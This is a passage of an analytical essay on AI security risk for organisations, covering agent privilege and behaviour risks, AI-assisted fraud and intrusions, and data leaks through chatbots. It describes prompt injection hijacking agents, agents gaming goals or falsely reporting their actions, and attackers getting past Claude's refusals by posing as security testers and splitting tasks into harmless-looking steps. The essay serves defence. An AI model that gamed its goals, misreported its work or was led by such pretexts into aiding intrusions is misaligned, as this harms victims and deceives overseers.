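Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and gains all the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

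This scenario is a good argument for integration. The attacker came in through a tool but could just as well have used a hostile email or a stolen key. Narrower access would have reduced the damage in all three cases, so the organisation could have fixed the problem without predicting the attack.

Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. For example, a customer support agent might check permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who compromises one component can keep using old approvals. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, as in the malfunction that became an attack. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. If several agents together approve a mistaken payment, the evidence may be scattered across logs that don't show which agent caused the mistake.

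These four classes mostly describe weaknesses in a system's access, set-up, connections or records. They overlap a good deal. For example, the purchasing agent's misleading logs could go under accountability, and its reliance on a vulnerable tool could go under structural risks. As with OWASP's list, the overlap is not a problem for an engineer checking a design.

### The mixed "behaviour" class

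The behaviour class is harder to defend. It covers ways agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. Its first example is the patch-installing agent that deletes firewall logs for an employee. This is an odd choice because the agent does exactly what the employee asks, and the agencies describe the same pattern, the confused deputy, under the privilege class.

The class also includes specification gaming, deception, unforeseen capabilities, and prompt injection. Four months earlier, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) had separated several of these. It set aside the risks that agents share with other software and divided the rest into attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. Prompt injection belongs to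 the first group and specification gaming to the third.

Mixing these cases may weaken the advice, depending on how much a single control can do. Least privilege is the obvious candidate, but it works much better for some than for others.

| Case in the behaviour class | What starts it | What least privilege does | What else the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee gets the patch agent to delete firewall logs | A request from someone without the authority | Prevents it, if the agent cannot change the logs | A person approves any request to delete logs |
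| An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots | A badly specified goal | Prevents it only if the agent can do its job without control over updates | Tests for specification gaming, and explicit rules on what the agent must not do |
| An agent gives a false account of its actions | The model's own behaviour | Limits what the agent can do, but does not expose the false account | Independent monitoring that compares the agent's reports with system logs |
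| An outsider's hidden instructions hijack an agent | Hostile text | Limits the damage, but does not stop the hijack | Filters for injected instructions, and checks on all input |

So the agencies do recommend different controls for different causes, but they list them by stage of work (designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent) rather than by class of risk. A team that followed the whole list would cover all four cases. The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would have kept the accountancy firm's email agent away from client files, whatever might have gone wrong with it.

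The mixed class therefore does little harm to the advice, but it could mislead a firm that used the five headings as its risk register. A firm that tested its email agent's goals for loopholes and marked "behaviour" as done would still not know how the agent responds to a hostile email.

### What the two views agree on

Neither side wants a single entry called "AI risk". Ordinary security already distinguishes between fraud, data leaks and misuse by insiders, so careful integration would achieve much of what supporters of separation want. Williams's complaint about "AI-specific" products also resembles the complaint about firms that buy one product for four threats.

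Both sides also accept that existing practices need some adaptation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for AI-specific practices alongside established controls, and acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code on the grounds that AI has "distinct differences to software", such as its exposure to indirect prompt injection. Fifteen months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre endorsed guidance that rejects a standalone discipline. These positions are compatible because a firm can use a special list of AI controls within its ordinary security programme.

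Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found the same mix of views among respondents to NIST's request. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and also that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. The first finding deserves some caution, because NIST's opening question asked which threats were unique to agents. Respondents' practical requests drew on both views. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists least privilege and a security profile specific to agents among the most repeated requests.

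### Where they part

There is disagreement over whether shared controls are enough, but good ones can make a specialised control hardly worth buying. Limits on access, for example, mostly reduce the loss per event rather than the number of events. In the accountancy firm's illustrative figures, a hijacked email agent costs £200,000 once every ten years, or £20,000 a year. If the firm let the agent open only the file of the client who had written in, and this cut the cost of a hijack to £20,000, the expected loss would fall to £2,000 a year. A filter that stopped half of all hijacks would then save £1,000 a year, compared with £10,000 without the access limit.

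Restricting an agent's access can't always prevent harm, because the agent may cause harm with access it needs. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at 45 tasks that researchers use to test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. For every task, they could construct a situation in which a legitimate user might want the same action. For instance, an attacker might have an agent change the recipient of a regular payment, but so might a customer whose landlord has a new bank account. One author wrote all the situations, so their plausibility is a matter of judgement. Still, a bank's agent that could never change a recipient would be of limited use.

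Siu and colleagues conclude that least privilege limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether an action suits the task. They propose checking who gave the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether each action serves it, and whether data stays where it should. They take these checks from older work on computer security, which supports the case for integration, but argue that current agent systems don't perform them properly.

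The comparison with employees has a similar weakness. Cisco Talos' rule would limit the damage from a compromised agent to what a compromised user could cause, but it doesn't make the two equally likely to be compromised. A receptionist with access to every client's file would probably question a stranger's request for someone else's tax return, whereas an agent with the same access might send it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes in *Agent Security RFI* that conventional software carries out predefined instructions while an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation also has to trust the agent's judgement.

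The two views also differ on whether a firm must know the cause of a threat to choose a control. The firm doesn't need to know the cause in the case of the purchasing agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice from August 2026 in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same approach. The advice recommended tight access, human oversight and sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment) against both unintended and malicious activity.

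The accountancy firm's email agent is a harder case. Restricting it to the sender's own file would limit a hijack but would not stop it sending unapproved tax figures, because those come from the right client's file and go to the right client. To prevent that, the firm would have to stop the agent from sending tax figures by itself. Both measures apply least privilege, but they remove different permissions. A thorough review would examine every permission, as a supporter of integration could reply, but in practice reviewers tend to find the dangers they have in mind. All three techniques that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried on a similar system missed excessive agency.

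Some advocates of separation overstate this point. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that an agent pursuing the wrong objectives with legitimate access is "entirely invisible" to conventional detection. That may be true of tools that detect only break-ins, but the firm could find the unapproved figures in the agent's sent mail if somebody thought to check it.

The last disagreement is about cost, which neither the six agencies nor Williams estimates. Separate classes take staff time and, Williams fears, may draw attention away from basic maintenance. But leaving a class out can mean that incidents go unreported. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing American definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Under such definitions, the accountancy firm's staff might treat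 the unapproved tax figures as a client service mistake and never tell the security team. An extra line on the incident form would cost almost nothing, but four separate teams, one for each role, could easily cost more than the £100,000 a year that the firm expects to lose.

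## Attackers who use AI, whether or not their target does

An organisation that banned AI because it found all of this too expensive would still face attackers who use it. If the accountancy firm switched off its chat assistant and email agent, nobody could hijack the agent, and it could not overstep its authority. Leaks would become rarer, though some staff would probably go on using chatbots on their phones. But the fraudster's email would still reach the payroll clerk, perhaps followed by a phone call in a copy of the managing partner's voice, and intruders would probe the firm's website just as quickly.

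Phishing was also the AI attack that security staff in O'Reilly's survey had met most often. Google's threat researchers assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If so, a defender gains more by asking which of the firm's defences relied on attacks being slow, clumsy or expensive than by working out whether AI wrote a particular email.

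### What AI changes for an attacker

The first change is that each attempt costs the attacker less. To write a convincing email to the payroll clerk, a fraudster has to find out who makes payments, who can order them and how that person writes. To use invented figures, suppose this takes an hour that the fraudster values at £20, and one such email in 5,000 produces a payment of £80,000. The average return is £16, so the fraudster loses money and looks for a bigger target. If a language model does the same work for 20p, the email is very profitable, and it would still make money if only one in 250,000 succeeded. Firms can therefore no longer rely on being too small to be worth the trouble, a defence that few would think to write down.

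Language models weaken two more familiar controls. Staff are trained to look for odd spelling and clumsy phrasing, and spam filters look for the same text arriving in many mailboxes, but a language model writes fluent business English and can word every message differently. Voice cloning causes a similar problem on the telephone, because a clerk can no longer confirm who is calling by recognising the partner's voice.

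AI also shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). A published fix reveals what was wrong with the software, and organisations that update monthly are relying on attackers to take a while to work it out. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI summarised a test of this on its page *Open-weight models*. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so even a firm that installed every update on release day would have been exposed.

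WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites, published a security update on 17 July 2026. The first probe reached the decoy servers of the security company ELLIO at 08:12 the next morning, and ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* puts the time from patch to mass exploitation at under 48 hours. Monthly patching is too slow for attackers who are already this quick, whether or not they had help from AI.

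The last change is in how much skill an attack requires. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* that less skilled attackers can now produce malware that evades detection and sift large amounts of stolen data, both of which used to need specialists. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google's researchers drew a similar conclusion in September 2026. Small firms often leave sophisticated intruders out of their threat models because they assume only governments employ them, and both warnings weaken that assumption.

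### A payment fraud and an espionage campaign

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) and mentioned a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing until joining a video call in which the CFO and several colleagues appeared to take part. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

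The Arup employee tried to verify the request, as employees are trained to do, but the reassurance came from the attackers, over a channel they had chosen. Whether Arup itself used AI made no difference.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI doing the technical work of an intrusion. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

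People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second.

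The campaign's methods were less novel, since it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code mostly connected those tools to the model. Claude's output also included passwords that didn't work and exaggerated the importance of public information, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten months later, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing the intrusion.

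Anthropic could observe only its own model, which it also sells to defenders, so its view of this as a "fundamental shift" warrants some caution. The details it reported are more persuasive because several of them, including the modest success rate and the made-up passwords, are unflattering to its product.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites, including WordPress sites, run on the programming language PHP. The accountancy firm's website may well be one of them, whatever the partners think of AI. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, researchers at Calif, working with AI, built exploits that worked. Two of the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

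The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it released patches to everyone on 21 October. Whittaker thinks the flaws largely stayed secret, whereas Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that details leaked before the planned disclosure. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before the public patches.

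Organisations around the world then hurried to patch before attackers with AI could catch up. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Successes were much rarer. One researcher recorded 35 on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy, and the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had spent nearly a week "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws, that is, paying for AI to work on them, but that reliable and indiscriminate exploitation was not yet happening. A dependable exploit may already have existed, though. The security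 company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit, which its chief executive called "production-grade" and said worked on standard server set-ups.

A narrower campaign did succeed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes the findings of Dream, an Israeli security company. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, listed about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet. They narrowed the list to 240 in four countries that ran suitable versions of the software, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

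The evidence that AI helped is circumstantial. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), whose title uses Dream's headline count of 25 machines, reports that the attackers had installed Claude Code and held access keys for an AI attack platform running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. The attackers had AI and probably used it, but nobody outside the group knows how much longer the job would have taken without it.

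### Remedies that miss the attacker, and remedies that don't

Suppose the accountancy firm's partners read about the Hong Kong case and consider two responses: an AI usage policy, which states what staff may do with chatbots, and a vendor assessment, in which the supplier of the chat assistant answers questions about where it stores data and how it trains its models. Both may be useful against other threats, but the policy binds only the firm's employees and the assessment only its supplier, so neither constrains the fraudster.

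An AI policy can do some good if it includes a rule that staff must never move money just because they recognise a voice or a face. But that rule belongs in the payment procedure, where the payroll clerk will see it, and it would be just as useful against a gifted human mimic. Vendor assessments can also help if the firm sends them to vendors that wouldn't be on a list of AI suppliers. For example, the company that hosts the firm's website decides how soon the server gets the PHP patch, and the maker of its firewall decides when there is an update to install.

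Most of the controls that work against this threat are old. To guard against payment fraud, the firm can require the clerk to ring the partner back on a number from the firm's own records, because a cloned voice may well answer the number in the email. If cheaper emails doubled the number of frauds in the firm's illustrative figures, the expected loss would rise from £40,000 to £80,000 a year. A call-back rule that stopped nine in ten frauds would cut it to £8,000, while the AI usage policy would leave it at £80,000.

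Phishing for passwords needs a different remedy. A passkey or hardware security key completes a login only at the genuine site's address, so an employee who follows a link to an imitation of the firm's login page has nothing to hand over, however well written the email is. This does not prevent the fraudulent payment, because the clerk who makes it has logged in properly.

Fast patching is the obvious defence against software flaws, but a small firm can also protect itself by taking its firewall's management page off the public internet. After the US government added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the last week of October, federal agencies had until that Thursday to patch. A small firm may not manage that, and it cannot repair the PHP inside another company's firewall. Hiding the management page doesn't depend on patching before attackers arrive. The attackers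 that Dream described began by searching for exposed pages, so their search would not have found a firm that had hidden its own. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this minimising the attack surface, which here means everything that an outsider can reach.

The agency also recommends layers of defence and better detection. An attacker's speed can make detection easier, because a system that tries stolen passwords several times a second does not look like an employee at work, provided that somebody is watching the logs. AI can help monitor those logs and decide which patches to install first. A firm that banned every AI tool because attackers use AI would therefore give up some useful defences and gain no protection from those attackers.

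### How much the AI suppliers' safeguards help

Stopping the attackers at the source might seem more efficient. Companies such as Anthropic train their models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use them and close the accounts of those who misuse them.

In the espionage campaign, the attackers got past Claude's training by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and by dividing the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Monitoring eventually detected them because their activity was so persistent, but several organisations had already lost data. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims it had identified.

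Developers cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute, since people who have the weights can often undo that training. Some developers seem to have made little effort to train refusals at all. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

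Safeguards on closed models therefore matter only as long as open models are worse. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had that summer estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and different versions of GLM, so the figures don't show whether the gap has begun to widen again. Open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where a long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

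Defenders with access to the best models can still use half a year to find flaws and fix them first, much as the PHP Foundation used its months of secrecy. But this protects only those who install the fixes, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint June warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious users.

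The gap matters even less for fraud. Breaking into a defended network may require the best model available, but much weaker ones can write a polite email asking for an urgent transfer. The accountancy firm can choose a careful supplier for its own chat assistant, but it can't stop a fraudster from using a different one.

### Old attacks at a lower price

Sceptics such as Ed Williams of LevelBlue say attackers with AI do what attackers have always done, only faster. The cases mostly support this. Impostors talked clerks into making payments long before anyone could fake a video call. The espionage group used standard tools, and PHP2Shell was a pair of bugs more than a decade old. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted to these bugs and to other flaws that AI had uncovered.

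The PHP episode is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the largest hosts had patched them before the public announcement, so luck and good preparation could explain why no wave of break-ins followed as much as any limit on AI could. Whittaker, who had expected one, concludes that "we got lucky". The bugs also went unrepaired for two years because people judged them harmless, until researchers with AI showed otherwise. Many organisations leave flaws unfixed for the same reason.

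The sceptics seem right about classification. Every case here fits under fraud, phishing or the exploitation of software flaws, so none needs a separate line for "AI attacks". But a large enough fall in the price of an attack can defeat a control without creating a new class of attack. The firm should keep the existing lines in its risk register, raise its estimates of how often these events will happen, and review any control that assumes it has weeks to react.

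Better evidence could still overturn this. Google announced a shift to autonomous attacks in November with *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), but autonomy alone doesn't settle the matter, because an agent may only be doing what a larger team of people could have done. Stronger evidence would be AI-run intrusions regularly getting past organisations that patch quickly, use phishing-resistant logins and watch their networks. Current tests can't show this, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and attackers aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Records of real break-ins would be more useful, provided investigators noted which control had failed and how long a fix had been available. The sceptics are right if the usual cause is still a failure to install an old patch.

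## Data leaking through AI tools without an attacker

A trainee at an accountancy firm pasted a client's draft accounts into a chatbot. Nobody attacked the firm, and the chatbot did what the trainee asked, so no patch would have prevented this.

Data can leak through AI tools in four ways. A supplier can keep what staff paste into the tool, a public link can expose a conversation, an internal assistant can show an employee files they should not be able to open, and a model can repeat text from its training data. The data reaches different people in each case, and most remedies address only one of the four.

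### Pasting into a chatbot

When an employee pastes text into a chatbot, it goes to the supplier's servers, which run the model and usually store the conversation. A court can order the supplier to keep that data. If the employee uses a personal ChatGPT account, their own settings determine whether OpenAI may train on the chat, and the firm can't control them. The firm can prevent the leak only beforehand, by blocking the upload or by offering staff an assistant on better terms, and afterwards it can only get the text deleted.

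In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a review at the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Officials learned of the uploads from the alerts, but the alerts did not keep the documents off OpenAI's servers. CISA said Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use, so this was not shadow AI, and checking a list of approved users would not have flagged it.

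In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. OpenAI may not have been free to remove everything, because on 13 May 2025 the court in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it had ordered it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but for more than four months it had to keep them, including chats that users had thought were temporary, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (2025).

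The order did not apply to every customer. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the position for each plan. (The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

| Plan | Does OpenAI train on the data? | Who normally controls deletion? | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user chooses | The user | Yes |
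| ChatGPT Team | Not by default | Each user | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | The organisation's administrators | No |
| API | Not by default | The customer, though OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Not by default | Nobody, because OpenAI stores nothing | No |

OpenAI had promised customers of ChatGPT Team and the ordinary API that it would not train on their data. The order did not change that promise, but it required OpenAI to store text that those customers had deleted.

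OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep new output from accounts linked to websites the publishers named. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and that it was not giving any of it to the newspaper at that time.

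Gottumukkala's uploads fell within those months. Even if he deleted the chats, OpenAI probably had to keep the model's answers. The phrase "output log data" may not cover the uploaded files, but a chatbot's summary of a contract reveals much of its content.

### What "no training" leaves open

In an enterprise contract, "no training" means the supplier won't use the customer's prompts, documents and answers to improve its models. OpenAI promises this by default for its business plans and its API. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will".

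Markovic reports that Mike Loukides of O'Reilly doubts customers can trust such terms, because model makers want data so badly that some have bought failing startups to get it. That demand gives suppliers a motive to break their terms, but it doesn't show that any of them has. The terms also cover little, even if suppliers keep them.

The largest gap is storage. OpenAI keeps API logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them. In ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans, chats stay in the user's account indefinitely by default, according to OpenAI's training site. Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more. If an employee pastes a client's financial accounts into a chat in March, they may still be there in December,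 and anyone who gets into the employee's ChatGPT account can read them.

Eligible API customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, and if the model passes data to another company's service, that company's retention rules apply.

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require storage of customer data for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, the related Mythos models and their successors, and makes zero retention unavailable by default. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only across many requests. The rule is meant to guard against attackers who use AI as a tool, but it also increases the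 amount of honest customers' data that could leak. A firm with a single entry for "AI risk" could easily count the rule as an improvement and overlook the added risk of a leak.

Many customers in regulated industries found the drawbacks of data retention too great. Anthropic plans to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and some customers can use zero retention until that system is ready. OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The two companies differ less than the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests, because OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice.

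People at the supplier may also read what it stores. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that its software flags. Each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. According to a copy of OpenAI's enterprise page captured by the tracking site ConductAtlas in July 2026, authorised employees can access API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised outside contractors can also access it.

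Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), the customer consents in advance to OpenAI's subcontractors. Customers who subscribe to notices hear of changes at least 15 days ahead and can object on reasonable data protection grounds, but this helps only if someone at the firm reads the notices. A court can also extend any storage period, as the New York Times case showed, so only data that the supplier never stored is certain to be beyond a court's reach.

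### Shared links

A chatbot's share button turns a private conversation into a web page. The user may send the address only to a colleague, but anyone who has it can open the page. If a search engine lists the page, anyone who searches for the right words can find it.

In July 2026 Reddit users showed how to find shared Claude conversations through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports that at least 200 appeared in the results. Some contained résumés with contact details, and others seemed to be work-related, including a request for help with an unpublished post on cloud security. Anthropic replied that users decide what to share and that nobody could guess the addresses. But Claude users had been told that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, which many people would take to mean the colleague they sent it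 to.

There was also a technical problem. A website can ask search engines not to fetch a page, through a file called robots.txt, or not to list it, through a "noindex" instruction on the page itself. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found that Anthropic had used both. Because robots.txt kept Google from fetching the pages, Google could not read the noindex instruction, but it could still list the pages' addresses if it found them on other sites.

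Anthropic had a precedent to learn from. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, 2025). Conversations people had already found included evaluations of job applicants and proprietary code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. Fortune (2025) reported similar problems with Meta's AI app and xAI's chatbot Grok, whose share button carried no warning.

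A "no training" promise is irrelevant here, because the supplier publishes the page at the user's request. The firm can tell staff to send colleagues the text instead of a link, and it can switch off public sharing if its plan allows that. It can't count on containing the leak afterwards. The Claude links disappeared from search results, but only after people had saved and circulated many of the conversations.

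### Files that were open all along

Suppose the accountancy firm connects its chat assistant to its internal files. Six years ago someone mistakenly shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. The trainee asks what managers at the firm earn. The assistant searches with the trainee's permissions, finds the folder and answers. In this case the data reaches a colleague, and the remedy is to correct the folder's sharing settings.

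The partners may make a category error by concluding that the AI has leaked confidential data and that they should switch it off or buy a filter for it. The trainee could have opened the folder at any time, as could a thief with the trainee's password, and both still could after the firm switched the assistant off. Many firms probably have folders like this one, since fewer than half the organisations in Syskit's study had completed a permission review.

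The assistant does make the folder much easier to find, though. The firm had been relying on obscurity without knowing it, just as small firms relied on being too small for fraudsters to bother with. Hiding sensitive folders from the assistant until someone has checked their permissions is sensible, provided the check is actually done.

If the user could have opened the file without the assistant, but shouldn't have been able to, the file's permissions are wrong. If they couldn't have opened it themselves, the application is at fault, perhaps because it searches with broad permissions of its own.

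Organisations could label emails confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant, from using them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that a coding error made Copilot ignore the policy for anything in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the emails were the users' own and that nobody had gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see.

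If that is right, a permission review would have found nothing to correct. The control that should have kept labelled text away from the model failed, and only Microsoft could repair it. Unlike the salary folder case, this was a fault in an AI product. It also suggests that firms shouldn't substitute labels for correct permissions, since for at least about two weeks the labels had no effect in two folders that most people use every day.

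### Memorised training data

A language model mostly learns general patterns from its training text, but it can also memorise some passages almost word for word and later reproduce them for anyone who uses it. This was one of the outcomes companies feared after Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023.

Several things have to go wrong in turn for the trainee's paste to leak this way. The supplier has to be free to train on the text, which a business contract normally rules out. The text has to remain after the supplier's data cleaning. The model has to memorise it, which is much more likely if the passage appears many times in the training data than if it appears once. Then somebody has to write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. A draft set of accounts that one person pasted once is therefore unlikely to leak this way.

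In its lawsuit, The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models produce verbatim copies of its articles, which are public and which other websites quote and copy. As Willison notes, the allegation covers both articles in the training data and articles that the system retrieves when it answers. An operator can block a source that the system retrieves, but deleting the original does not remove a passage that the model has memorised, so the supplier has to filter the model's answers or retrain it. Because the allegation concerns published journalism, it is little evidence of how often private documents reach strangers.

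The accountancy firm can stop this kind of leak only by keeping its data out of training. The "no training" promise therefore protects best against the leak that is probably the least likely of the four.

### How much staff paste, and whether bans help

Figures for how often staff paste sensitive data into unapproved tools are unreliable. Markovic reports that over half the respondents in O'Reilly's survey said co-workers did so at least occasionally. But respondents mostly can't see their colleagues' screens, and "occasionally" could mean once a year.

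Steve Bradford of SailPoint writes in TechRadar's *Why employees, not threat actors, are 2026's biggest risk* that two in three British organisations admit they can't track whether employees are sharing data through approved tools, and 35% of businesses admit that staff share it through external ones. These figures deserve little weight, because Bradford doesn't explain how they were collected and SailPoint sells software that tracks such sharing. Organisations that can't track sharing through approved tools are also unlikely to know what staff share through external ones.

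Neither set of figures is a count of actual prompts. To get a useful rate, researchers would define "sensitive" beforehand, then randomly sample what employees typed at firms that hadn't chosen to buy a monitoring product. The accountancy firm would learn more from a month of its own web logs, where it could at least count the staff who visit chatbot sites.

Some firms respond by banning chatbots. Critics usually object that staff will keep using them out of the firm's sight. Loukides argues that people without guidance turn to whatever gets the job done, and Bradford argues that staff abandon slow approved tools for faster public ones. The survey gives this some indirect support. Respondents called shadow AI widespread about as often under a basic AI policy as under none, but only about half as often under a comprehensive one. If a rule alone changed behaviour, even a basic policy should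 have made some difference. However, a basic policy is not necessarily a ban, so comparing the same firms before and after a ban would give much better evidence.

On the firm's illustrative figures, a ban could increase leaks by moving pasting to devices the software doesn't cover. Staff paste client data four times a year, and each paste costs £5,000. Software that stops four in five saves £16,000 a year and lets 0.8 pastes through. If the firm adds a ban and half the pasting moves to personal phones, the software covers only two pastes a year. It stops 1.6 of them, saving £8,000 for the same £20,000 price, and 2.4 pastes get through in total. With that split, the ban would have to deter more than two-thirds of all pasting to reduce the number of leaks.

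With an approved assistant, the trainee still pastes in the accounts, but the supplier has a contract with the firm, and the firm may be able to set how long the text is kept. Bradford recommends building such tools into the software that staff already use and avoiding restrictions that make the tools frustrating. This seems a better first step than a ban, although Gottumukkala's uploads show that people with permission to use a tool can still put the wrong documents into it.

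### What data loss prevention can see

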